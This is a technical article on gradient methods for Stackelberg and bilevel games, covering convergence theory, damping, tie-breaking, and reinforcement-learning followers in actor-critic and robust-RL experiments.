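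Gradient training on this game can understate the leader's loss because the follower gets stuck at a local optimum. Suppose x starts at 0.5 and the follower starts near π. The leader's gradient pushes x down through zero. The follower stays near π, which is still a local optimum, although a reply near −π is now better. The leader ends at x = −1 with an apparent loss of 0.39. A follower that searched the whole range would reply with y = −3.34 and raise that loss to 1.65. A verifier could likewise look safe because the prover it trained against never left its local optimum.

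### Why zero-sum games have no false attractors

Stackelberg dynamics describe training in the limit of very small steps, where the leader moves against its response gradient and the follower against its ordinary gradient. Fiez and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, the only resting points that attract these dynamics are differential Stackelberg equilibria.

The correction is zero at any resting point of a zero-sum game, as shown earlier, so the leader's direct gradient must be zero there too. The resting points are therefore the same as those of ordinary gradient descent, and the correction changes only which of them attract the players.

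To find out which do, consider how the players' velocities change when one of them moves slightly away from the resting point:

| | Change per unit of x | Change per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the leader | −S | 0 |
| Velocity of the follower | −B | −H |

The matrix has a zero block because moving y changes the leader's direct gradient by −Bᵀ and the correction by +Bᵀ, which cancel. The same cancellation removed the rotation in the earlier two-number example. The zero block makes the matrix block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of −S and −H. If all of these are negative, which means that S and H are positive definite, the players return to the resting point after any small displacement. Positive definiteness of S and H, together with the two zero gradients, gives the four conditions of the definition.

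Making the follower learn τ times as fast as the leader multiplies the bottom row by τ and leaves the matrix block-triangular. Near a resting point of a zero-sum game, the result therefore holds for any ratio of learning rates.

*On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) gives two small games that show how ordinary gradients differ. The leader minimises f over x and the follower maximises it over y, and each game's only resting point is zero. The thresholds and the last row follow from the formulas above.

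| | f = −3x² − y² + 4xy | f = 3x² + y² + 4xy |
|---|---|---|
| H and S | 2 and 2 | −2 and −2 |
| Is zero a differential Stackelberg equilibrium? | Yes | No |
| Ordinary gradients, equal learning rates | Move away from it | Converge to it |
| Ordinary gradients, follower more than 3 times as fast | Converge to it | Move away from it |
| Response gradient | Converges to it | Moves away from it |

In the right-hand game, zero is the follower's worst reply to x = 0, yet ordinary gradient descent converges there. Wang and colleagues found that four modified versions of gradient descent did too.

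### Followers that respond exactly and followers that learn

The result so far identifies the points that attract the players once they are close. Fiez and colleagues also study convergence over a whole training run with noisy gradients.

If the follower plays its exact best response at every step, the leader is running stochastic gradient descent on F. Under the assumptions listed below, the leader converges with probability 1 to a local Stackelberg solution. The proof also relies on an assumption missing from the proposition, that F has a resting point that attracts the leader from every starting point. Without this assumption, F could slope downwards forever, and the leader would then never converge.

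A real follower takes gradient steps instead. Fiez and colleagues then require timescale separation, meaning that the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's shrinks to zero. In their market simulation, the rates at step k were 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower, so the follower's rate was 10 times the leader's after a thousand steps and 100 times after a million. Because the leader barely moves while the follower adapts, the follower stays close to r(x) and the leader approximately descends F. In zero-sum games, the pair converge with probability 1 to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that their parameters stay bounded.

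#### What "locked in" promises

Two further theorems describe what happens after a finite number of steps. Suppose the players have come close enough to a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium by step n₀. The theorems give a lower bound on the probability that, after a further waiting period, the follower stays within a chosen tolerance ε of its best response, and the leader within ε of its equilibrium strategy, at every later step. The bound is 1 minus several infinite sums, whose terms have forms such as exp(−C√(ε/γ)), where γ is the follower's learning rate or the ratio of the two players' rates. The smaller these are when the players get close to the equilibrium, the less likely noise is to push them away again.

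The theorems do not guarantee that the players will ever get close to an equilibrium. They also leave the constants C unspecified, and the bound can be very weak. With the learning rates from the market simulation, a tolerance of 0.01 and every constant set to 1, the sum involving the ratio of the rates falls below 5 per cent only when n₀ exceeds about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ steps. This figure depends on the constants, but the result is best read as a statement about the long run.

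### What the theorems assume

In plain words, the convergence results for a learning follower require the following:

- The losses are smooth, so that neither player's update direction changes abruptly.
- Both learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The leader's rate shrinks faster than the follower's.
- The noise averages out, so that the leader's estimate of the response gradient is correct on average.
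- The follower's Hessian is invertible.
- For each x, the follower has a single resting point r(x), which it reaches from any start and which moves at a limited rate as x changes.
- F has a resting point that attracts the leader from every start.
- The parameters of both players stay bounded.

The convergence guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about F. If one resting point attracts the leader from everywhere, it must be the global minimum of F. Fiez and colleagues also state local versions, which replace the global assumptions with a start near an equilibrium. When gradients are noisy, the "locked in" theorems are the safer guide to local convergence, since an unlucky run of noise can carry the players away from the equilibrium.

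The experiments in the same paper do not always meet these conditions. In the covariance experiment, the leader's learning rate began at 0.015 and fell by 0.001 per cent per step, so the rates sum to 1,500 rather than infinity. In an experiment where two players choose positions on a circle, the follower's rate was 1/√k, so the squares of the rates sum to infinity.

The assumption about noise is also harder to meet than it looks, because the response gradient contains the inverse of the follower's curvature. Suppose half of all batches give the follower a curvature of 1 and the other half a curvature of 3. The true curvature is 2, and its inverse is 0.5. But the average of the inverses is 0.67, so a leader that inverts the curvature of each batch overestimates the correction by a third, however many batches it averages.

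### General-sum games

Fiez and colleagues warn that the dynamics are less reliable in general-sum games, where the players may cycle or settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. When y moves, the resulting changes in the leader's direct gradient and in the correction no longer cancel, so the matrix in the proof is not block-triangular.

Two small examples, constructed here from quadratic losses, show both failures. In the first, the leader's loss is 1.5y² − x² and the follower's is (y − x)²/2. The follower's best response is y = x, so F = x²/2, and x = y = 0 is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The response gradient is −2x + 3y. With equal learning rates, the players spiral away from the equilibrium. They circle it forever if the follower learns exactly twice as fast as the leader, and converge to it if the follower learns faster than that.

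Now let the leader's loss be 1.5x² − 2y² and the follower's be xy − y²/2. At x = y = 0, the follower's loss is at a maximum in y, and F is at a maximum in x. The players still converge to this point when their learning rates are equal, but they move away from it when the follower's learning rate is more than three times the leader's.

Both problems disappear if the follower learns fast enough, and the same is true near any resting point where H and S are invertible. As the learning-rate ratio τ grows, the eigenvalues split into a fast group close to those of −τH and a slow group close to those of −S. Both groups are negative only at a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Since the prover-verifier game is general-sum, a designer whose verifier leads has good reason to train the prover much faster than the verifier, but cannot know in advance how much faster is enough.

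### Ordinary gradients with a faster follower

In a zero-sum game, ordinary gradient descent can also have the right attractors, without using second derivatives. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the follower's speed advantage grows without bound, the attractors are exactly the strict local minimax points (the zero-sum name for differential Stackelberg equilibria), except possibly at points where the follower's Hessian is singular.

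They also prove that no single ratio works for every game. Fiez and Ratliff prove that each differential Stackelberg equilibrium has a finite τ\* such that the equilibrium attracts the players whenever the ratio τ exceeds τ\*, and they show how to calculate τ\* exactly. The two results are consistent because τ\* depends on the game. For example, if f = −ax²/2 + bxy − y²/2 with b² > a > 0, the equilibrium at zero attracts the players only when τ > a, and a can be arbitrarily large.

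Calculating τ\* requires knowing the equilibrium, so a designer has to guess. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* shows that a ratio proportional to the condition number κ of the follower's local problem is necessary and sufficient, which gives a rule of thumb. It also notes that GAN practitioners usually give both players similar learning rates, far from that ratio.

None of this applies to general-sum games. In those games, ordinary gradient updates usually converge to a point other than the Stackelberg equilibrium, no matter how fast the follower learns, as in the market with two firms.

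### Follow-the-ridge

Wang and colleagues put the correction in the follower's update instead. If f is a landscape and the follower climbs it, the best responses form a ridge. A leader that takes an ordinary gradient step moves the pair off the ridge, and the follower has to climb back. Their method, follow-the-ridge, has the follower move along with the leader:

change in y = ordinary gradient step + J × (change in x)

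Here J is the response Jacobian, −H⁻¹B. In the game f = −3x² − y² + 4xy, J is 2, so the follower adds two units for every unit the leader moves. Ordinary gradients diverge in this game when the learning rates are equal, but follow-the-ridge converges.

In zero-sum games, the leader keeps its ordinary gradient, and the method has the same attractors as the response gradient. In general-sum games, the leader uses the response gradient and the follower adds its own correction. Wang and colleagues prove that this version converges only to local Stackelberg equilibria. It also fixes both quadratic examples above at equal learning rates, because the follower's distance from its best response changes independently of the leader.

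The method still has to apply H⁻¹. It also changes how the follower trains, which is possible if the designer controls both models but not if the prover belongs to someone else. Wang and colleagues also replaced Hz = v with H²z = Hv, because H² never has negative eigenvalues and conjugate gradient can solve the new system. But squaring H squares its condition number, so by the bound given earlier, a problem with κ = 100 would need 265 iterations instead of 27.

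In tests on GANs, follow-the-ridge found all three clusters in a one-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians and brought both players' gradients close to zero, while ordinary gradient training missed some of the clusters. On handwritten zeros and ones, its gradients shrank much faster than with ordinary training but never reached zero, and the images were not correspondingly better. Convergence in the sense of these theorems does not guarantee a better generator.

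### How fast do the players converge?

The clearest convergence rates come from bilevel optimisation, which usually assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive number μ everywhere. Let ℓ be the largest curvature and κ = ℓ/μ the condition number. The basic argument without noise has two parts.

If the follower takes gradient steps of size 1/ℓ, each step multiplies its distance from r(x) by at most 1 − 1/κ. It therefore needs no more steps than the truncated series needs terms to reach the same accuracy.

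For the leader, suppose that the gradient of F changes by at most L per unit of x, and that the leader takes steps of size 1/L along an estimate of the response gradient with error e. Each step lowers F by at least (‖∇F‖² − ‖e‖²)/2L. Adding up T steps gives

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2L (F(x₀) − min F)/T + average of ‖e‖².

The squared gradient therefore shrinks as 1/T until it reaches a floor set by the error, and more follower steps can lower that floor. The leader ends up at a point where F is nearly flat, but that point may not be a minimum.

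In a general-sum game, the constant L can grow with the cube of κ, because differentiating the correction produces a term with three copies of H⁻¹. In a zero-sum game, the second derivative of F contains only one copy, so L grows in proportion to κ.

Jin and colleagues give a rate for zero-sum games that assumes nothing about the follower's curvature. In their algorithm, a search procedure finds a reply within ε of the follower's best payoff, and the leader takes an ordinary gradient step against that reply. F may have kinks where the best reply changes, so they measure progress on a smoothed version of F. The average squared gradient of this version shrinks as 1/√T, down to a floor of 4ℓε, where ℓ now bounds how fast the gradient of f changes. With every constant set to 1 and no error, reducing the bound to 0.0001 takes 1.6 billion steps, compared with 20,000 in the strongly convex case.

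This algorithm matches adversarial training of a verifier on false claims, where the verifier's loss is the negative of the prover's. But the theorem assumes that the search comes within ε of the globally best attack, which is hard to find.

*Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, by Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, keeps ordinary gradient steps but replaces strong convexity of the follower's loss with the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared norm of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. The loss (y₁ + y₂ − x)²/2 meets it. That loss is not strongly convex, because every point on the line y₁ + y₂ = x is a minimum, but gradient descent still reaches the line quickly.

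In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which point on the line the follower reaches, because the follower's loss, and therefore the leader's, is the same everywhere on it. In a general-sum game where the leader's loss also depends on y₁ − y₂, the leader's result depends on where the follower started, because gradient descent on the follower's loss never changes y₁ − y₂.

### Flat directions and damping

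Nearly all the results above need an invertible Hessian, which neural networks rarely have. As Prakash and colleagues noted, most curvatures of a network cluster around zero. H⁻¹ doesn't exist if any direction is exactly flat, and it is huge along directions that are nearly flat. Suppose the follower's loss in one parameter is 0.0005y² − 0.01xy. The curvature is 0.001 and the best response is y = 10x, so the leader's gradient is computed as if the follower moves ten units for each unit of x. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the follower would need about 10,000 steps to cover two thirds of that distance.

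*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) drops the invertibility condition for zero-sum games. It shows that ordinary gradients with a faster follower avoid some equilibria where H is singular, and that extragradient can find them. In extragradient, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In the product game from the first section, the follower's Hessian is zero, and ordinary gradients fail to converge at any ratio of learning rates. Ordinary steps moved the pair away from the resting point in that example, but fifty extragradient steps of size 0.1 from the same start reduce the distance from 0.707 to 0.551.

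Methods that use the response gradient usually rely on damping, which replaces H with H + δI. Yang and colleagues state in general form that a larger δ moves the leader's update from the full response gradient towards the ordinary one, as it did in the two-number game.

The damped leader update has been interpreted as assuming that the follower's loss includes a penalty of (δ/2)‖y‖² for large parameters. That penalty would also move the follower's best response towards zero, which the damped formula ignores. A penalty of (δ/2)‖y − y₀‖², where y₀ is the follower's current position, fits the formula better. The leader's update then assumes that the follower is penalized for moving away from y₀.

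Damping can also approximate the effect of limited follower training. In a flat direction, the damped inverse is about 1/δ, while unrolling K follower steps with learning rate α gives about αK. The two agree when K = 1/(αδ). At a learning rate of 0.001, the damping of 50 that Prakash and colleagues used corresponds to about 20 follower steps, and the 5000 that Fiez and colleagues used on handwritten digits corresponds to a fifth of a step.

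But damping also undermines the proof for zero-sum games, because the zero in the matrix of velocities becomes nonzero. The two games of Wang and colleagues show the consequences when both players have the same learning rate:

- With f = −3x² − y² + 4xy, the players converge to the equilibrium if δ is below 2. Above 2 they move away from it, as they do with ordinary gradients.
- With f = 3x² + y² + 4xy, the players move away from the false resting point if δ is below 2, and converge to it if δ is above 2.

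In the second game, H is −2, so H + δI is positive definite exactly when the damping δ is above 2. Conjugate gradient needs a positive definite matrix, so a designer might well raise δ until the solver stops failing. Doing so in this game would remove the protection against false attractors that the response gradient was meant to provide.

### Ties between best responses

When the follower has several best responses, F(x) is not well defined until we specify which one the follower picks. Under favourable tie-breaking, the follower picks the response the leader likes best, and under unfavourable tie-breaking, the one the leader likes least. Fiez and colleagues use the unfavourable rule in their general definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their convergence theorems assume a unique best response, so they don't need the rule.

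Ties cause less trouble in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. F therefore has a kink but no jump when the best reply switches. Jin and colleagues show that a zero-sum game with continuous losses and bounded strategies always has a global Stackelberg solution. In a general-sum game, two tied replies can give the leader very different losses, so F can jump.

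#### A best response that jumps

Suppose the follower chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimise −xy. Its best response is the sign of x: −1 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive. At x = 0, every y is equally good. The leader's cost is (x − 1)² + 2.5(y + 1), so

- for x > 0, F(x) = (x − 1)² + 5
- for x < 0, F(x) = (x − 1)².

The best response is constant on each side of x = 0, so its derivative and the correction are both zero except at the jump, where the derivative doesn't exist. A leader that starts at x = 2 descends to x = 1 and stops there with a loss of 5. The loss is close to 1 just below x = 0, but the gradient carries no information about that region.

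Starting on the better side doesn't help either. From x = −1, with a step size of 0.1, the leader moves to −0.6, −0.28 and then −0.024, where its cost is 1.05. The next step takes it to 0.18, where the follower switches and the leader's cost rises to 5.67. The leader then converges to x = 1, where its cost is 5.

Whether the leader can achieve a cost of exactly 1 depends on how the follower breaks the tie at x = 0. Under favourable tie-breaking, the follower plays −1, the cost is 1, and x = 0 is the leader's optimal choice. Under unfavourable tie-breaking, the follower plays 1 and the cost is 6. The leader can then bring its cost arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing x slightly below zero, but it can never reach 1, so no Stackelberg equilibrium exists. In practice, a designer would choose a slightly negative x, with some margin in case the follower's training is imprecise.

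Making the follower respond gradually can help the gradient find the jump. Suppose the follower chooses between −1 and 1 at random, and pays a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a fair coin. Its average choice is then tanh(x/β), a smooth curve, and the correction is no longer zero. Starting from x = 2, the leader ends up as follows:

| β | Final x | Cost against the penalised follower | Cost once the penalty is removed |
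|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 3.45 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.35 | 5.36 |

With β = 0.1, the curve is so steep near zero and so flat elsewhere that the leader stops where it did before. With β = 1, the leader crosses zero and ends close to the best available cost. With β = 2, the follower reacts so weakly that the leader stops too early, on the wrong side of the jump. A designer who compared only training costs would choose β = 2, which gives the worst result once the follower's penalty is removed.

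## How does the method work when the follower learns by reinforcement learning?

A follower trained by reinforcement learning acts in an environment, collects rewards and adjusts itself to raise its average total reward. It has no formula for its loss, so the leader has to estimate every term of the response gradient, including the follower's second derivatives, from sampled behaviour.

### Derivatives from sampled behaviour

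The follower's policy π_y(a | s) is the probability that the follower takes action a in state s, and the leader's policy π_x is defined the same way for the leader's actions. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. The follower's return, R₂, is the total reward it receives along the trajectory, and its loss is the negative of its average return.

The parameters y affect this average only by making some trajectories more likely than others. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the two policies' probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to y removes every term except the follower's:

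s_y = Σₜ ∇_y log π_y(aₜ | sₜ)

This vector is called the score. It points in the direction that would make the sampled actions more likely. The policy gradient theorem says that

∇_y f₂ = −E[R₂ s_y].

The follower can estimate the gradient of its expected return by running its policy, multiplying each trajectory's score (the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters) by its return, and averaging. This doesn't require a model of the environment.

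Differentiating again produces a second score in each formula:

B = −E[R₂ s_y s_xᵀ]

H = −E[R₂ (s_y s_yᵀ + ∇_y s_y)]

Here s_x is the leader's score. If R₁ is the leader's return and its loss is −E[R₁], then g_y = −E[R₁ s_y]. Conjugate gradient needs only products of H with a vector v, and averaging −R₂ [s_y (s_y·v) + (∇_y s_y) v] over the same trajectories gives these products.

The calculation is slightly easier when the prover's reward is the verifier's score for each message. The leader's parameters then enter the reward directly, so B = −E[s_y (∇_x R₂)ᵀ], which contains only one score function. The formula for H stays the same.

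### Which terms are noisy?

The market with two firms shows roughly how large the noise is. Each firm draws its output from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its Nash output, and observes only the resulting profits. The table gives the noise in a single sample of each derivative of firm 2's loss. The last column subtracts firm 2's average profit from every sample as a baseline, which doesn't change the averages of the derivative estimates.

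| | True value | Standard deviation, no baseline | Standard deviation, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1,131 | 34 |
| B | 1 | 1,132 | 59 |
| H | 2 | 1,597 | 48 |

Even with the baseline, estimating H to within 10 per cent (one standard error) takes about 58,000 samples, and estimating B to the same precision takes about 340,000. H and B are each a single number here, and the game has only one round.

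The noise in B and H grows as the policies become more certain. If both firms vary their output by only 0.1, the standard deviation stays at 34 for the gradient but rises to 476 for H and 583 for B. The noise also grows with trajectory length, because the score is a sum over steps. If one reward arrives after T steps, the noise grows roughly as √T in the gradient and roughly as T in the second derivatives.

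Software can also get H badly wrong without any warning. Programmers usually implement the policy gradient by automatically differentiating −R₂ log π_y. Differentiating that expression twice gives the ∇_y s_y term but omits the s_y s_yᵀ term. In the market example, where H should be 2, this gives 1,132 without a baseline and 0 with one.

### Why the inverse is biased

An estimate of H can be correct on average while its inverse is not, as the earlier example with batch curvatures of 1 and 3 showed. When the error is small, the inverse is on average too large by a fraction of roughly (standard error / true value)². With 10,000 samples in the market example, the standard error of H is 0.48 and the correction is on average about 7 per cent too large, even if B and g_y are exact. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 1.5, and about one batch in ten gives a negative curvature estimate, which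 reverses the correction. Estimates near zero make the correction very large.

Damping prevents these extremes by making the correction smaller. With δ = 10, the leader multiplies by about 0.08 instead of 0.5 in almost every batch, so the estimate is less noisy but consistently low.

If the leader estimates B, H and g_y from the same trajectories, their errors are correlated, which adds a second source of bias. Using separate batches for the three terms removes that correlation but not the bias from inverting an estimate of H. A truncated series avoids both problems if every multiplication by H uses a fresh batch, because the average of a product of independent estimates equals the product of their averages. Only the truncation error then remains, but every term of the series needs a new batch of trajectories.

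### Actors and critics

Many reinforcement learners already contain two models, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts returns. The actor uses these predictions in place of noisy samples. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) made one model the leader and the other the follower.

The paper's simplest example is a one-step task. The actor chooses a number θ and receives a reward of −θ²/5, and the critic predicts wθ. A fully adapted critic sets w = −θ/5 and predicts the reward exactly. The actor's ordinary gradient is then w, which is half the true slope of −2θ/5, and the response correction supplies the other half. In the simulations, ordinary gradients cycled around the solution at θ = 0, while the response gradient went directly to it. The paper's local convergence theorem does not cover this example because the critic's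 curvature, 2θ², is zero at the solution.

The follower learns by reinforcement only when the critic leads. When the actor leads, the critic follows and learns by regression, which makes the second derivatives much easier to estimate. The critic's Hessian is mostly an average of products of its own ordinary gradients and contains no scores. The mixed derivative contains one score, from the actor.

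The experiments used three base algorithms on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop. Among these, DDPG trains a deterministic actor to maximize the value the critic predicts, and soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Base algorithm | Tasks | Actor leads | Critic leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic actor-critic | CartPole, Reacher, Hopper, Walker2d | Best on every task when the critic takes 80 steps per actor step | Not tested |
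| DDPG | HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d | Clearly better than DDPG on every task | Better than DDPG overall, but not on Walker2d |
| SAC | The same four | Similar to SAC or better, with a less clear advantage | No clear advantage |

Zheng and colleagues claim in the abstract that the Stackelberg versions "always perform at least as well" as the originals, but the Walker2d result shows that this holds only when the actor leads. Actor-led versions also outperformed critic-led ones throughout. The researchers attribute this to the critic's loss being roughly quadratic, which gives the critic a well-defined best response, whereas the actor's objective is closer to linear. They suspect that SAC gains little because its bonus for unpredictability already gives the actor's objective some curvature.

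The best evidence for the correction itself comes from CartPole. The response gradient with one critic step per actor step beat ordinary training with 80 critic steps per actor step, so the gain cannot come from a better-adapted critic. CartPole was also the only task that needed no damping, and its critic has only about 2,400 parameters.

The other tasks used δ = 500. Where the critic's curvature is far below 500, this makes the method close to LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.002. Each comparison used the same networks and learning rates for both methods. Even with equal learning rates, the correction doubles the actor's step in the one-step example, so some of the gain may come from larger steps, as in the covariance experiment. Training also took about twice as long with the correction, which the learning curves don't show because they are plotted against environment steps rather than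 computing time. The paper does not give the number of random seeds.

The convergence theorem assumes that the leader's gradient estimates are right on average. In practice, Zheng and colleagues average each term separately and then multiply the results, which they call a heuristic. They leave open how the batch size affects their estimate of the follower's Hessian.

### An adversary that follows

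*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower that learns by reinforcement. The leader is an agent that must cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the follower is an adversary that controls those conditions during training.

In the usual zero-sum version, the adversary simply minimises the agent's return. It can then make the task impossible, which teaches the agent nothing. Huang and colleagues give the adversary a mixed objective instead:

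α × (minus the agent's return) + (1 − α) × (the best return any agent could get under the same conditions)

A separately trained "oracle" agent estimates the second part. At α = 0.5, the adversary looks for conditions where the agent does badly but a better agent would do well.

The objective also determines when the correction matters. The oracle term doesn't depend on the leader's parameters, so B is proportional to α and the correction is zero at α = 0. Against a fully adapted adversary, the correction is also zero at α = 1, where the game is zero-sum, so it can be nonzero only when α is between 0 and 1.

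In one task, the agent had to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane, and the agent's reward stayed at the lowest possible value. With α = 0.5 and the response gradient, the agent learned to merge and then move away from the other car. In the other task, the agent had to land a spacecraft whose controls responded up to ten steps late during training. The new method outperformed the baselines, particularly at delays of zero to three steps. Each result averages five seeds, with 48 test episodes per trained policy.

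These comparisons changed the game and the update rule together. Two further tests help to separate them:

- With the game fixed at α = 0.5, the response gradient gave more stable training and less variable results than alternating updates or an adversary that took three steps for each of the agent's. The gain here does come from the update rule.
- With the response gradient kept and α varied, agents were robust at 0.4 and 0.5, too cautious at 0.6 and 1, and not robust at 0. The correction could not rescue a badly chosen objective.

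LOLA was a baseline only in the zero-sum game, so the fixed-game test does not show whether the inverse Hessian improves on LOLA's one-step look-ahead. The method needed damping to keep the estimated Hessian invertible. Huang and colleagues say that the computing resources needed for the Hessian grow with the square of the number of policy parameters, and they leave more efficient methods to future work.

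### Giving one competitor the lead

Yang and colleagues applied the response gradient to zero-sum contests between simulated robots. They built on MADDPG, an extension of DDPG in which both players share a critic during training. The critic predicts the return from the state and both players' actions, so the leader can differentiate through the critic and both policies without using scores.

This removes much of the sampling noise but makes the leader depend on the critic's curvature. A critic trained to predict returns can do so well and still have inaccurate second derivatives. If it uses ReLU units, as is common, the critic is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivative in the two actions is zero almost everywhere and the estimated correction disappears. The paper's printed formula for the follower's Hessian also omits the term that contains the critic's curvature, although automatic differentiation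 would normally include it.

#### Cart-poles joined by a spring

In the simplest contest, each player balances a pole on a cart and tries to topple the other's pole through a spring that connects them. Yang and colleagues set the damping to δ = 1, trained four pairs with different seeds, and had every first player meet every second player 20 times. With ordinary training, the first player's mean score was 49.8, with results from −877 to 920. When it led, its mean was 135 and its worst result was −87. In a second version, the first player had only 30 per cent of its opponent's maximum force and did significantly worse under ordinary training. Leading brought its mean score back up to 4.6, which is about even.

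#### A hopping robot under attack

Here the leader is a one-legged hopping robot and the follower is an adversary that pushes its foot. The table below gives mean returns over 20 seeds, with ten games per seed against the adversary. The method in the last column uses PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and approximates a Stackelberg game by letting the adversary take ten times as many update steps as the robot.

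| Test | MADDPG | MADDPG with response gradient | PPO | PPO with faster adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 1,602 | 5,114 | 474 | 522 |
| No disturbance | 2,437 | 5,415 | 496 | 510 |
| Random pushes up to 0.1 N | 2,424 | 5,463 | 486 | 531 |
| Random pushes up to 10 N | 1,991 | 4,928 | 474 | 540 |

The MADDPG differences are statistically significant, but the PPO differences are not. Results varied widely between the robots trained as leaders, with a standard deviation of 3,333 against the trained adversary. Part of the gain came from better hopping in general, since training the robot as leader more than doubled its return even without a disturbance. But the robots trained as leaders also lost 6 per cent of their return when attacked, compared with 34 per cent for the others.

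Yang and colleagues conclude that using the response gradient is a more effective way to make an agent the leader than speeding up the follower, with similar amounts of computation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two approaches used different base algorithms, and PPO, which was used with the faster follower, performed poorly from the start. The experiment didn't test MADDPG with a faster follower, which could make the response gradient unnecessary in a zero-sum game.

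Yang and colleagues also chose the damping, δ = 5000, by grid search, so the new method had a setting to tune that plain MADDPG lacks. By the earlier approximation K = 1/(αδ), the leader anticipated about two and a half follower steps in flat directions, compared with 1,000 in the cart-pole contest. The damping that worked therefore differed greatly between tasks, and they leave a principled way of choosing it to future work.

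#### Fencing

The last contest was between two robot arms with swords. The attacker scores a point by reaching a target area but loses ten points if the defender's sword touches its sword there. Training with ten seeds in each of seven settings produced 70 attackers, and each played 100 games against a hand-written defender. The best two had trained as leaders, with δ = 500 and δ = 50, and had learned to lure the defender into an awkward position before striking. However, many attackers in every setting played cautiously and scored near zero, and some of the aggressive ones did badly. The result suggests that training as the leader sometimes produces better strategies, but it does not show a reliable improvement.

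### What is proved about bilevel reinforcement learning?

Since 2024, theorists have mostly avoided the follower's Hessian by changing the follower's objective. They add an entropy bonus of strength λ, which rewards the follower for keeping its actions unpredictable. The follower then has exactly one best policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Here Q is the return the follower can expect after that action, including future bonuses. Differentiating gives

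∇_x log π\*(a | s) = (1/λ) ∇_x A(s, a),

where A, the advantage, is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state. The leader can estimate the right-hand side from trajectories by adding up how its own change would alter the rewards that follow each action. The factor 1/λ takes the place of the inverse Hessian, so there is no noisy matrix to invert, although the estimate becomes noisier as λ shrinks. The earlier example of a prover with a KL penalty was a one-step case of the same idea, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the closed form for a follower of that kind.

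*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure for a leader that sets the rules for one or more followers, such as a government setting taxes. The leader needs only sampled trajectories, and the followers can train by any method that gets close enough to their best policy. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) derives a gradient from the equation that the regularised follower's values satisfy at its optimum. This method also uses only first derivatives.

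Two papers bound the number of samples needed, which is separate from the number of leader updates. In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first such bound. It applies to continuous states and actions, and their analysis relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) improve the bound with an entropy-regularised follower and no longer need that condition for the leader's objective.

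In the table, ε is the target accuracy. The notation O(ε⁻²) means the count grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², and a tilde means the rate omits logarithmic factors.

| Work | Leader updates | Follower iterations or samples |
|---|---|---|
| Thoma and colleagues | O(ε⁻²) | From O(log 1/ε) to Õ(ε⁻¹) follower iterations per leader update, depending on how the follower learns |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | O(ε⁻¹) | A separate stochastic version has its own sample bound |
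| Gaur and colleagues | – | Õ(ε⁻³) samples in total |
| Saxena and colleagues | O(ε⁻¹) | Õ(ε⁻²) samples in total |

For ε = 0.01, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the last two rows give 1,000,000 and 10,000 samples. But the constants can be large and the assumptions differ, so these rates are a better guide to how the number of samples scales than to how many a particular run needs.

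The closed form also describes a follower that can choose any action probabilities in every state. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly treats the policy as a table with one distribution per state. A neural network that shares weights across states may respond differently, especially if its training stops early. The paper's method gradually reduces the entropy bonus so that the leader ends up solving the original problem. If the follower then has several best policies, the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which may be neither the best nor the worst for the leader. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most existing analyses do not cover followers with hard constraints on their behaviour.

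The tests are small by the standards of current AI systems. Thoma and colleagues tried their method on reward shaping and tax design. The HalfCheetah networks of Zheng and colleagues had roughly 70,000 parameters each. For larger problems, some researchers drop the correction for the follower's response. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the follower learns faster than the leader, and the leader treats the follower's latest parameters as fixed.

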